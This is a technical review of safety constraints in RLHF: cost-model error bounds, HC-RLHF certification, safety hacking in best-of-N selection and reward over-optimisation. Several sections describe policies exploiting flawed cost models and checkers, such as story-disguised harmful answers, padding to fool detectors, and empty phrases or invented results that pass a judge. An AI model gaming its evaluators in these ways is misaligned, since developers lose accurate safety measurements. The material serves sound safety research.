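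When the method chose the start and goal of each demonstration, it classified between 99.6% and 100% of test points correctly for simulated wheeled robots and three differently shaped obstacles, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when the start and goal were random. For a simulated quadcopter, the accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 94.2%. Most of the gain was near the edges of obstacles, where a planner seeking the shortest route is most likely to go. A solver that knew the true constraint computed the simulated routes, so these tests leave out human error. Asking people for these demonstrations would also carry some risk, because the start and goal have to be close to a boundary that the model has not yet located. In the experiments, the method accepted most of these points if it estimated that they were at least 55% likely to be safe, and used a threshold of 30% for some.

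## What satisfying the learned constraint guarantees

Whether a developer learns the cost from labels, comparisons or demonstrations, they know at the end of training only that the average learned cost is within the limit on a sample of the policy's responses. The true cost can still be over the limit because of three separate errors.

### From measured cost to true cost

For any trained policy,

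true average cost − limit = (measured learned cost − limit) + sampling error + model error + label error.

Sampling error is the policy's long-run average learned cost minus the average on the sample. Model error is the average labelled cost minus the average learned cost, and label error is the average true cost minus the average labelled cost. The averages in model error and label error are over the trained policy's own responses. Everything on the right-hand side cancels except the average true cost and the limit, so the equation holds for every policy and every cost model.

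All three costs in the equation must be on the same scale. Suppose a harmful response has a true cost of 1 and a harmless one has a true cost of 0. The labelled cost is 1 if annotators flag the response and 0 otherwise, and the learned cost is the estimated probability of a flag. The limit is 5%, and the developer measures an average learned cost of 2% on 2,000 responses.

| Quantity | Value | Change from the row above |
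|---|---|---|
| Limit | 5.0% | |
| Learned cost, measured on the sample | 2.0% | −3.0 points |
| Learned cost, long-run average | 2.3% | +0.3 (sampling error) |
| Labelled cost | 4.8% | +2.5 (model error) |
| True cost | 6.5% | +1.7 (label error) |

The measured cost is less than half of the limit, but the true cost exceeds the limit by 1.5 points.

The developer sees only the first two rows. A sampling error of 0.3 points is typical with 2,000 responses. A much larger sample would remove it, and the policy would still pass with a measured cost of 2.3%. The developer needs human labels for the trained policy's responses to estimate the model error, and a better judge than the annotators to estimate the label error.

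Model error and label error are net figures, so opposite mistakes cancel. Out of 10,000 responses from this policy, 650 are harmful. If annotators miss 210 of them and flag 40 harmless responses, they flag 480 in total. The label error is the difference between 650 and 480, or 1.7 percentage points, although 250 labels are wrong. If annotators flagged 210 harmless responses instead of 40, the label error would be zero.

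### Why low test error does not bound model error

Developers usually test a cost model on the kind of responses it was trained on, which often come from the reference policy. But the equation uses the model's error on the trained policy's responses, and training can make a rare kind of response common.

Suppose 4% of the reference policy's answers present advice as fiction, and the learned cost is 0.5 too low on these answers and correct on the rest. The average error under the reference policy is 0.02. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is √(0.04 × 0.5²) = 0.1. If training produces a policy that always answers in this fictional style, the model error is 0.5, even though the cost model has not changed.

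The coverage coefficient measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, averaged over the trained policy's responses. The coefficient is 1 if the two policies are identical. In the two-answer example from the first section, the reference policy gave each answer half of the time and the constrained policy gave A one time in three, so the coefficient is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 4/3 = 1.11. In the fiction example, every answer the trained policy gives is 25 times as common as before, so the coefficient is 25.

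Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this coefficient to analyse errors in learned rewards, and the same argument works for costs. Write w for the ratio of the two probabilities and e for the size of the cost model's error on a response. Then

average of e under the trained policy = average of w × e under the reference policy

≤ √(average of w² under the reference policy) × √(average of e² under the reference policy).

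The second step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Averaging w² over the reference policy's responses gives the same number as averaging w over the trained policy's, so the first square root is the square root of the coverage coefficient. The second is the root-mean-square error. Therefore

model error ≤ root-mean-square error under the reference policy × √(coverage coefficient).

An error of 0.1 and a coefficient of 25 give a bound of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. The fiction example reaches this value, so no tighter bound can follow from these two numbers alone.

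A better method of selecting responses does not remove the square root either. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method, there is a case where the reward model has the stated error and the method still gets less reward than some policy whose coefficient is at most C. The shortfall is at least a quarter of error × √C, or 0.125 with the numbers above. The proof applies to coefficients of 16 or more.

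*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the coefficient as an "amplification factor" for reward-model error and separates the effect of new prompts from the effect of a new policy. Suppose one kind of prompt grows from 1% to 10% of the traffic. The coefficient for the prompts alone is then 0.1²/0.01 + 0.9²/0.99 = 1.82. If the policy's coefficient is 25 on every prompt, the combined coefficient is 45, and the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.67 without further training.

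### When the bound is useless

On a scale from 0 to 1, no error can be larger than 1, so with a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound is uninformative once the coefficient reaches 100. For a cost model with yes-or-no verdicts, the root-mean-square error is the square root of the share of wrong verdicts. Safe RLHF's third-round cost model misclassified about 14% of its test responses, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.38. If those responses were typical of the reference policy, the bound would be uninformative once the coefficient reached about 7.

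Certifying a limit takes far more accuracy. In the example with a limit of 5% and a measured cost of 2%, model error could be at most 3 percentage points, even with no sampling or label error. At a coefficient of 25, the bound guarantees this only if the root-mean-square error is at most 0.006. For a yes-or-no cost model, that means at most 36 wrong verdicts per million.

The coefficient is infinite if the trained policy gives any response that the reference policy never gives. A language model gives nearly every response some probability, but that probability can be tiny. Suppose the trained policy gives one response 1% of the time, the reference policy gives it once in ten billion times, and the two are otherwise alike. The coefficient is then about a million, and an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 100.

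Here the bound greatly exaggerates the danger, because a response that makes up 1% of the output can add at most 0.01 to the average error. A developer who treats that response separately and applies the bound to the rest gets a total of about 0.11. A large coefficient therefore means only that the reference policy's test data can't rule out a large error. A small sample can also miss the responses that make the coefficient large. If the trained policy gave the same response 0.1% of the time, the coefficient would be about 10,000, but a sample of 500 responses would probably not include that response.

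The usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, does little to limit the coefficient because it averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself. In the example with a coefficient of a million, the KL divergence is only 0.17. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that ordinary RLHF keeps the divergence at or below 2R/β, where the learned reward lies between −R and R and β is the weight on staying close to the reference policy. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the bound is 100, which permits a coefficient of e^100, a number with 44 digits. Huang and colleagues instead penalise half of the coefficient's excess over 1, which limits large ratios more directly.

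Even a low coefficient only stops training from amplifying errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that harmful responses from the reference policy remain if a safety filter has already approved them.

### Controlling sampling error

Sampling error is the easiest of the three to control, because it shrinks with more data and standard statistical methods can bound it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Yaswanth Chittepu, Blossom Metevier and colleagues present HC-RLHF, a training method built around such a bound.

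The form of HC-RLHF's guarantee goes back to *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), in which the user chooses a minimum performance and a tolerance δ. The algorithm returns a policy that performs below that minimum with probability at most δ. It learns from records that include the rewards, so its guarantee is about the quantity that matters rather than a learned score. HC-RLHF, which Philip Thomas also co-wrote, gives the same kind of guarantee about a learned cost.

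HC-RLHF splits the prompts into two sets, one for training the policy and one for testing it afterward. If the policy fails the test, the method returns "no solution found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

Training uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average learned cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ limit.

Training checks the constraint thousands of times on the same data, so the policy it selects tends to look safer than it is. The researchers therefore set K well above what the final test would require. With batches of 128 responses, 4,000 test prompts and a tolerance of 10%, their formula gives a K of about 0.5, so if the costs have a standard deviation of 5, training has to bring the average cost about 2.5 below the limit.

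For the final test, the policy answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The method then calculates an upper bound on the policy's long-run average cost:

upper bound = average + t × standard deviation / √(number of prompts).

At a tolerance of 10%, t is about 1.28 for a large test. The policy passes if the upper bound is within the limit. With a limit of 0, an average of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 5, a test on 4,000 prompts gives an upper bound of −0.2, so the policy passes. With the same values but only 100 prompts, the upper bound is 0.34, and the method returns no policy.

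The theorem guarantees that HC-RLHF has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy whose average learned cost exceeds the limit. Such a policy can pass the test only if the upper bound falls below the policy's actual average learned cost, and a valid upper bound does so with a probability of at most δ. The bound's validity depends on the data split, because the test prompts must play no part in choosing the policy.

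The 10% is the chance that a run returns a policy that violates the constraint. The share of returned policies that violate it can be much higher. If training always produced policies slightly over the limit, the test would wrongly pass up to one in ten of them, and every policy it returned would violate the constraint. Repeating failed runs until one passes can also raise the chance of returning a bad policy above 10%. If each attempt produces a bad policy with a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in ten independent attempts is 65%.

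The proof also assumes that the average score on the test prompts follows a normal distribution. This is reasonable for large tests but can fail for small ones when harm is rare. If 99% of responses score −0.1 and 1% score 12, the average is 0.021, just over a limit of 0. A test on 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the responses that score 12, in which case the policy passes. With 4,000 prompts, missing all of them is practically impossible.

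The researchers offer Hoeffding's inequality as a substitute that works for any distribution with a known range, but it is stricter. If costs lie between −20 and 20, the policy's average cost on 4,000 test prompts must be at least 0.68 below the limit, compared with 0.10 for the t-test in the earlier example.

### What the theorem leaves out

In the theorem, "unsafe" means an average learned cost above the limit, so it controls only for sampling error. If the limit is 5%, a policy with a measured cost of 2% and a true cost of 6.5% would pass the test. A million test prompts would only make a pass more certain, because the long-run learned cost is within the limit.

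The zero point of HC-RLHF's cost model is also arbitrary, because the team trained the model on comparisons alone. They left out the loss terms that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, which they describe as artificially spreading the scores. Adding the same constant to every score could change which policies pass without invalidating the theorem, so a certificate at 0 does not correspond to any particular level of harm.

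The guarantee also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The researchers acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose 5% of prompts are attacks, and the average response cost is 10 for attacks and −3 for other prompts. The overall average is then −2.35. If attacks rise to 25% of prompts, the average rises to 0.25, which is over the limit even though the policy responds to each kind of prompt exactly as before.

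Other guarantees also apply only to the learned cost, including the penalty theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Chittepu and colleagues, in their work on steering a model without retraining it, prove that the multiplier λ they calculate from a sample is close to the ideal one. They treat the cost model as fixed, so the theorem covers only the error in estimating λ. Its worst-case constants are so large that reducing just one of the error terms to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt, even with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 1 and β equal to 1. In their experiments, the calibration worked much better than this worst case.

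Those experiments show how far two measures of harm can diverge. The team picked the best of several responses from a small Llama model with no penalty for harm, with the calibrated λ of 0.6, and with a stricter λ of 2. Safe RLHF's released cost model scored the responses as highly harmful without the penalty and much less harmful with it, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings hardly changed.

Chittepu and colleagues trust the cost model more here. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, which suggests that it largely rated overall quality. The correlation between the released reward and cost models was 0.13. This is a fair criticism of GPT-4o-mini as a judge, but it does not show that the cost model is right, because a model can separate harm from helpfulness and still rate harm inaccurately.

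The same problem arises in systems that plan with a learned model of the world. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that a plan can satisfy its internal cost condition even when the model mispredicts the real cost or the cost omits a relevant harm. It also warns that a theorem about expected cost does not guarantee that every run will satisfy the constraint.

### The evidence for HC-RLHF

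To test the theorem, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with a limit of 0 and a tolerance of 10%. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from the same data. All 30 policies passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set.

If the real failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would all succeed only 4% of the time, so the result fits the theorem. Pessimistic training kept the learned cost low, but the safety test never had to reject a policy, so the runs provide little evidence of how well the test catches bad policies. The same cost model also scored the held-out set, so the runs provide no evidence about model error or label error.

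A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. The researchers did only one run per limit, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate. The pattern is still plausible, because Safe RLHF is designed to reach an average at the limit itself, which leaves no margin if the result ends slightly above it.

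As a check independent of the cost model, GPT-4o-mini compared responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 unseen prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. It also rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. The harmlessness lead is close to what chance could produce with 100 prompts, though Qwen2.5-3B gave a similar result of 49 to 33. These comparisons suggest that HC-RLHF reduces harm somewhat, but they can't show whether either policy is within a limit on true harm.

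The researchers' argument for the guarantee is separate from how well HC-RLHF performs in these comparisons. With Safe RLHF, they write, a developer cannot reliably know in advance whether a given limit or amount of data will produce a policy that meets the constraint. HC-RLHF either returns a policy that has passed a test with a known error rate or returns nothing. They consider the option of returning nothing especially important in high-risk settings, where a policy that looks good but was trained on limited or conflicting data could do harm.

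That is an advantage because it rules out a lucky sample as the explanation for an apparently safe result. The proof also works for any score that the developer can measure without bias on independent test responses. If the developer used fresh human labels instead of the cost model's scores, the same test would bound the labelled cost.

### Guarantees based on human preferences

Another way to avoid certifying a model's scores is to state the guarantee in terms of the true reward. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) does this with an algorithm called POSTPI. The user supplies a dataset of human preferences, an initial policy and a tolerance δ. POSTPI then has at most a δ probability of returning a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true reward, which nobody observes. Tse and colleagues report that the guarantee held reliably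 in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks.

Comparing two policies avoids the missing-zero problem. If harmlessness is the reward, the guarantee would be that the new policy is probably no more harmful than the initial one. If the initial policy did harm in 10% of its responses, the new one could too. The comparison can guarantee an absolute limit on harm only if the initial policy has already been shown to meet that limit.

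Preferences are the only evidence about the true reward, so a guarantee of this kind has to assume how the two are related. The assumption must make it possible to infer how much better one outcome is than another, as the Bradley-Terry model does, because a policy can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if a new policy beats the old one by 1 point in 90% of comparisons and loses by 20 points in the rest, its average reward is 1.1 points lower. The preferences also have to be informative about the kinds of behaviour in which the two policies differ.

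If these assumptions hold, a guarantee under the true reward covers model error as well as sampling error. Label error violates the assumptions, because when people regularly overlook a kind of harm, their preferences look just like sound judgements.

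## How optimisation exploits errors in the learned cost

The coverage coefficient shows how much damage the cost model's errors could do, but not whether training will exploit them. That depends on which responses training favours, and both the reward and the cost in the training score can push the policy towards responses whose harm the cost model misses.

### Pressure from the reward and the multiplier

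Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a cautious one that is harmless, a blunt one that gives dangerous instructions, and a disguised one that gives the same instructions as dialogue in a story. The cost model scores the disguised answer as safer than the cautious one.

| Answer | Share under the reference policy | Reward | Learned cost | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 49% | 1 | −1 | No |
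| Blunt | 50% | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Disguised | 1% | 3 | −2 | Yes |

With β = 1, the earlier formula for the best policy gives the following results at different values of the multiplier λ.

| λ | Cautious | Blunt | Disguised | Average learned cost | Harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 86.8% | 1.7% | 1.59 | 88.5% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 21.0% | 23.0% | −0.60 | 44.0% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 0.9% | 52.2% | −1.50 | 53.1% |
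| 4 | 10.8% | 0.0% | 89.2% | −1.89 | 89.2% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 halves the harm, because the policy shifts from the blunt answer to the other two. By λ = 2 the policy rarely gives the blunt answer, so it can lower the learned cost further only by replacing cautious answers with disguised ones. At λ = 4 it does as much harm as it did with no constraint. The average learned cost falls with each increase in λ in the table, so a developer who watches only that number would think the policy was steadily getting safer.

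The reward can increase the disguised answer's share even if the cost model doesn't favour that answer. If the disguised and cautious answers both have a learned cost of −1, λ affects them equally, but the disguised answer's reward is still higher by 2. As λ grows, the disguised answer's share rises from 1.7% and levels off at 13.1%. If their rewards were also equal, its share would never exceed 2%.

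### A harm the cost model cannot see

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives an even simpler example of a constraint that no multiplier can enforce. In it, teams of agents learn mostly inside a learned simulator. The policy trains on the cost that the simulator predicts, but the multiplier depends on the cost measured in real episodes.

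In the example, an agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and true cost 0 and an unsafe action with reward 1 and true cost 1. The cost limit is 0. The unsafe event never occurred in the training data, so the learned cost is 0 for both actions. The training score, reward − λ × learned cost, is then 0 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one, whatever λ is. The agent takes the unsafe action, the measured cost exceeds the limit by 1, and λ rises by one step. The same thing happens in every later round. Measuring the real cost detects the violation, but raising λ doesn't improve the policy because λ multiplies a learned cost of 0.

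A multiplier λ that follows the learned cost, as in Safe RLHF, would never rise in response, because the average learned cost is 0, which meets the limit.

Measuring the real cost does correct some errors. If the cost model halves every cost, doubling λ restores the right balance between reward and cost, and the multiplier keeps rising until it gets there. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that

average measured cost − limit ≤ (final λ − starting λ)/(step size × number of rounds).

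If λ settles, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the long-run average meets the limit. In the two-action example, λ grows by one step size each round, so the right-hand side stays at 1, the size of the violation. A multiplier cannot correct errors that change which action looks safer.

The simulator underestimated real costs in 17 of the 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings with reported percentages. In one of these, a StarCraft battle of eight units against eight, the cost predictions had almost no bias on recorded data, so the error more likely came from the simulator's forecast of what would happen next. Basing the multiplier on measured cost gave a final average cost of 2.05 in this battle, compared with 2.49 when it was based on simulated cost, but with three runs each the difference could be chance.

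The cost fell to 1.75 with λ fixed at 1, but rose to 8, the maximum, with λ fixed at 5. With so much weight on cost, the agents avoided combat and never won. This raised the cost because the rules add cost for the team's surviving units if enemies remain at the end. Avoiding combat probably had a low cost in the simulated episodes because they covered only 14 steps.

### Safety hacking

Selecting among finished responses can also exploit errors in the learned cost, without any training. A common method samples several responses from a fixed model, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto analyse this method in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* and define safety hacking as selecting a response that passes the learned constraint but violates the true one.

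Harm in the selected responses has two causes, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of harmful responses among those the filter approves. Amplification is the further increase that occurs when ranking by reward favours those harmful responses. With 1% contamination, a system that picked at random among the approved responses would select a harmful one 1% of the time, but picking by reward can give a very different rate.

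Suppose that 1% of draws are harmful responses that the learned cost wrongly scores as safe, and that each of them has a higher learned reward than any safe response. The system then returns a harmful response whenever it draws at least one of them. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500.

Usually some safe responses have high rewards as well. Pick any reward level t. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above t, and let b be the same chance for a missed harm. Wachi and colleagues prove that with N draws the chance of safety hacking is at least

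(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

and at most

1 − (1 − b)^N + (1 − a − b)^N.

The lower bound is the chance that no safe response is above t while at least one missed harm is, in which case the optimiser must select a missed harm. The upper bound is one minus the chance that some safe response is above t while no missed harm is, in which case the optimiser must select a safe response. Both bounds hold for every t, so an analyst can look for the value that makes them tightest.

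If N draws produce on average at most 0.1 safe responses and at least 3 missed harms above some level, the chance of safety hacking is at least 0.9 × (1 − e^(−3)) ≈ 86%. If they instead produce on average at least 3 safe responses and at most 0.1 missed harms above that level, the chance is at most 0.1 + e^(−3) ≈ 15%.

By the same reasoning, the chance of safety hacking approaches 100% as N grows if missed harms have a heavier upper tail of reward than safe responses. This means that for each N we can choose a reward level so that, as N grows, the expected number of safe responses above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of missed harms above it grows without limit. Average rewards don't matter, because a search over many draws returns only the highest-reward responses.

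A simulation by Wachi and colleagues shows how choosing the response with the highest learned reward can select rare harms, even when they usually score lower than safe responses. In the simulation, 39% of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1% are harmful but also pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The true reward is 0.8 for safe responses and 0.2 for missed harms. The learned reward adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for missed harms. The share of returned responses that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws.

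That many draws include about 3,200 safe responses, and the best of them typically has a learned reward of about 1.5. They include only about 80 missed harms, but the best of those scores about 2.6. When the researchers gave both groups the same error of 0.2, more searching made the system safer, and safety hacking disappeared by 32 draws.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Wachi and colleagues also show that safety hacking can occur when both learned models are extremely accurate on average. In their construction, the language model gives a safe response almost always and a harmful one with probability ε. The filter wrongly approves the harmful response, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. Both learned models are exactly right about the safe response, so their root-mean-square errors are proportional to √ε and approach zero as ε does. The harmful response is selected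 whenever it appears among the N sampled responses, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in 10,000, safety hacking is 95% likely with about 30,000 samples.

A low error rate still limits the risk. The system can return a missed harm only if it has drawn one, so if each draw has probability ε of being a missed harm, the chance of returning one after N draws is at most N × ε. With an ε of one in 10,000, that chance is at most 1% for 100 draws, but for 100,000 draws the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The error rate therefore has to be small relative to the amount of search.

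The same problem arises in training, which has no fixed number of draws, when a reward model has low error but the policy trained on it has high regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, measured here from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* when low average error in a reward model guarantees low regret for the policy that maximises it.

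It does if the error is small enough and the training data give every response some probability. The trouble is how small "small enough" is. For a single prompt, their sufficient condition simplifies to

average error < (probability of the rarest response) × (allowed regret)/√2,

where the error is a fraction of the reward's range. If the rarest response makes up one billionth of the data and the allowed regret is 0.1, the average error must be below 7 in 100 billion. No developer could check that, and the researchers prove that the condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

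If a developer tolerates an average error of, for example, 1% in the reward model, optimisation can select any bad policy whose responses make up less than 1% of the data. The reward model can be correct on all other responses and give the bad ones a huge score. Its average error stays under 1% because the data contain so few of them, but maximising the score selects the bad policy. This can still happen with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, though the bad responses then have to be even rarer in the data.

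Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that can answer a dangerous question in many styles, for example in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are at least 100 distinct styles, at least one will make up no more than 1% of the data, however the developer collects it. A large error on that style then adds little to the average error. The same argument applies to a cost model that is wrong about one rare style of harm.

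These worst-case results show that a reward model with such an error could pass the test, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues expect neural networks to do better than the worst case, and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

An older theorem, proved by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, is broader but weaker. If two reward functions rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same value, then switching from some policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem applies whenever a policy's probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends it to learned simulators. For an imperfect learned cost, it means there is nearly always a change to the policy that lowers the score and raises the harm, as the move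 from λ = 1 to λ = 4 did in the three-answer example. The theorem can't be used to predict whether training will make that change.

### Staying close to the filtered responses

One remedy is to limit how strongly selection can favour any response. The starting point is the filtered reference distribution, which is what remains of the reference policy once the filter has removed the responses it rejects. If κ is the contamination and C is the coverage coefficient measured against this distribution, Wachi and colleagues prove that

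share of missed harm ≤ κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

With 1% contamination, the limit is 1% at C = 1, 11% at C = 2 and 21% at C = 5. The number of draws does not appear in the formula, so more search cannot raise the harm above this limit while C stays fixed.

Their method for controlling C, constrained pessimistic sampling, first caps the learned rewards at both ends. It then picks an approved response at random, with probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds a cut-off. A weight β sets how cautious the method is, and C is at most 1 + (range of capped rewards)/β. In the simulation above, with a range of 4 and β = 1, C is at most 5 and the formula limits harm to 34%. Actual harm was between 1.5% and 2.4%, even with 8,192 draws. With β = 0.02, the method behaved more like ordinary selection, and harm rose to 15%.

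Staying close to the filtered distribution does not reduce contamination. The method also cannot distinguish harmful approved responses from safe ones, so it can still make the harmful ones more likely within the limit. The limit also reduces reward somewhat, because it holds back the most useful safe responses along with the misjudged ones.

### Safety hacking in language models

To measure the effect in practice, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, for each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harm. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and ranked them with Beaver, the released Safe RLHF reward model. They used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark in place of true safety labels. They then replaced the reward model with Skywork, a newer one, and, separately, the filter with Google's ShieldGemma.

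The table gives the share of returned responses that HarmBench classified as harmful. The last two columns split the figure for 256 draws by cause, with small discrepancies from rounding.

| Filter and reward model | 1 draw | 256 draws | Only harmful responses passed | Harmful response outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
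| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With 256 draws, a safe response was nearly always available. Most of the harm occurred because Beaver scored a harmful response highest. Harm did not rise comparably when the response was chosen at random from those approved. As the number of draws grew, the learned reward of the returned responses increased, but a separate judge, GPT-5 mini, rated them lower on a scale combining safety and usefulness.

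Replacing the Beaver reward model with Skywork reversed the trend, although the responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels stayed the same. Beaver's training may explain this. Safe RLHF uses separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and only the cost model is trained to penalise harm. The reward model can therefore give high scores to harmful responses that a cost model or filter misses.

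With the Skywork reward model, 8.7% of the responses selected by pessimistic sampling were harmful, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection. Limiting the search is a disadvantage when the reward model already prefers safe responses.

The increase with Beaver is modest, far from the near-certain failure in the simulation. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the responses counted as missed harm may be harmless. The theorems cover independent draws that the system filters once. Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods which steer towards high scores as they go might amplify errors more, but did not test this.

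### From over-optimisation curves to a data limit

Researchers had measured a similar effect in rewards before anyone studied it in safety constraints. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model, whose score for any response they treated as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised policies against those. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Past a certain point it fell, even though the learned reward was still rising.

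The original experiments found no clear rule for how this turning point depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, and K the KL divergence allowed, then

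gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

With pM = 1,000, the logarithm is 7.6 and the gain is at most 3.9σ. Allowing a divergence of more than 7.6 cannot raise this limit and gives training more room to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to only 4.5σ. The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

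If the reward is harmlessness, the formula limits how much real safety a policy can gain from a set of comparisons, but not how much it can lose once it starts exploiting errors. The label errors in the model are also random, so the formula does not cover the case where annotators consistently overlook one kind of harm.

Removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar declines in direct preference optimisation. The survey also reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. Training on human approval can also lead people to approve wrong answers more often.

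### Evidence from automatic checkers

The clearest experiments on which errors a policy exploits come from mathematics and programming, where models train against an automatic checker. Researchers can work out the right answers to these problems, so they can follow the exploitation step by step. A checker that accepts a wrong answer is like a cost model that misses harm, and one that rejects a right answer is like a cost model that raises a false alarm.

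Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals and built specific faults into the checker that graded their answers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. When the checker consistently rejected right answers, this also mainly delayed learning, even when it rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other kept to English but padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector.

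Checkers that consistently accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. In one test, the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who survey 58 studies of checker errors in *Checking the Checkers*, report that 85.6% of answers were correct with a sound checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

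Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of answers containing the trigger, relative to other answers to the same question. If a common trigger tends to appear in bad answers, performance collapses, because training rewards those answers and penalises good ones by comparison. If it tends to appear in good answers, it only removes the reward for improving further.

The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting only those just above the right answer, or only those just below it, halved the range of accepted errors but gave worse results. The researchers suggest that this one-sided fault taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

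Random errors are less dangerous because they leave the order of responses intact. If a checker accepts a random fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a random fraction m of right ones, the expected score of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by 1 − a − m, the same factor that appeared in the correction for noisy labels. As long as this factor is positive, training still favours right answers, but more weakly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a maths benchmark from 75.85% to 72.02%, but a different model collapsed at 30%.

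Faults that nobody planted can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model used as a judge that tended to approve empty phrases that typically open an argument. After training against this judge, the policy produced only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs on a maths benchmark collapsed, mostly into blank answers. Retraining the judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

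This evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The checker in these studies also supplies the reward. Under a harm constraint, however, a harmful response that the cost model wrongly scores as safe only avoids a penalty. Training makes such responses more common only if they also have a high reward or an unusually low learned cost.

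### When errors go unexploited

A policy exploits an error only if it produces the misjudged response often enough for training to reinforce it. In the three-answer example, suppose the reference policy gave the disguised answer one time in a billion instead of one in a hundred. Under the formula for the best policy, λ would then have to reach about 18 before that answer became as common as the cautious one. A real training run that samples a few million responses would probably never sample it.

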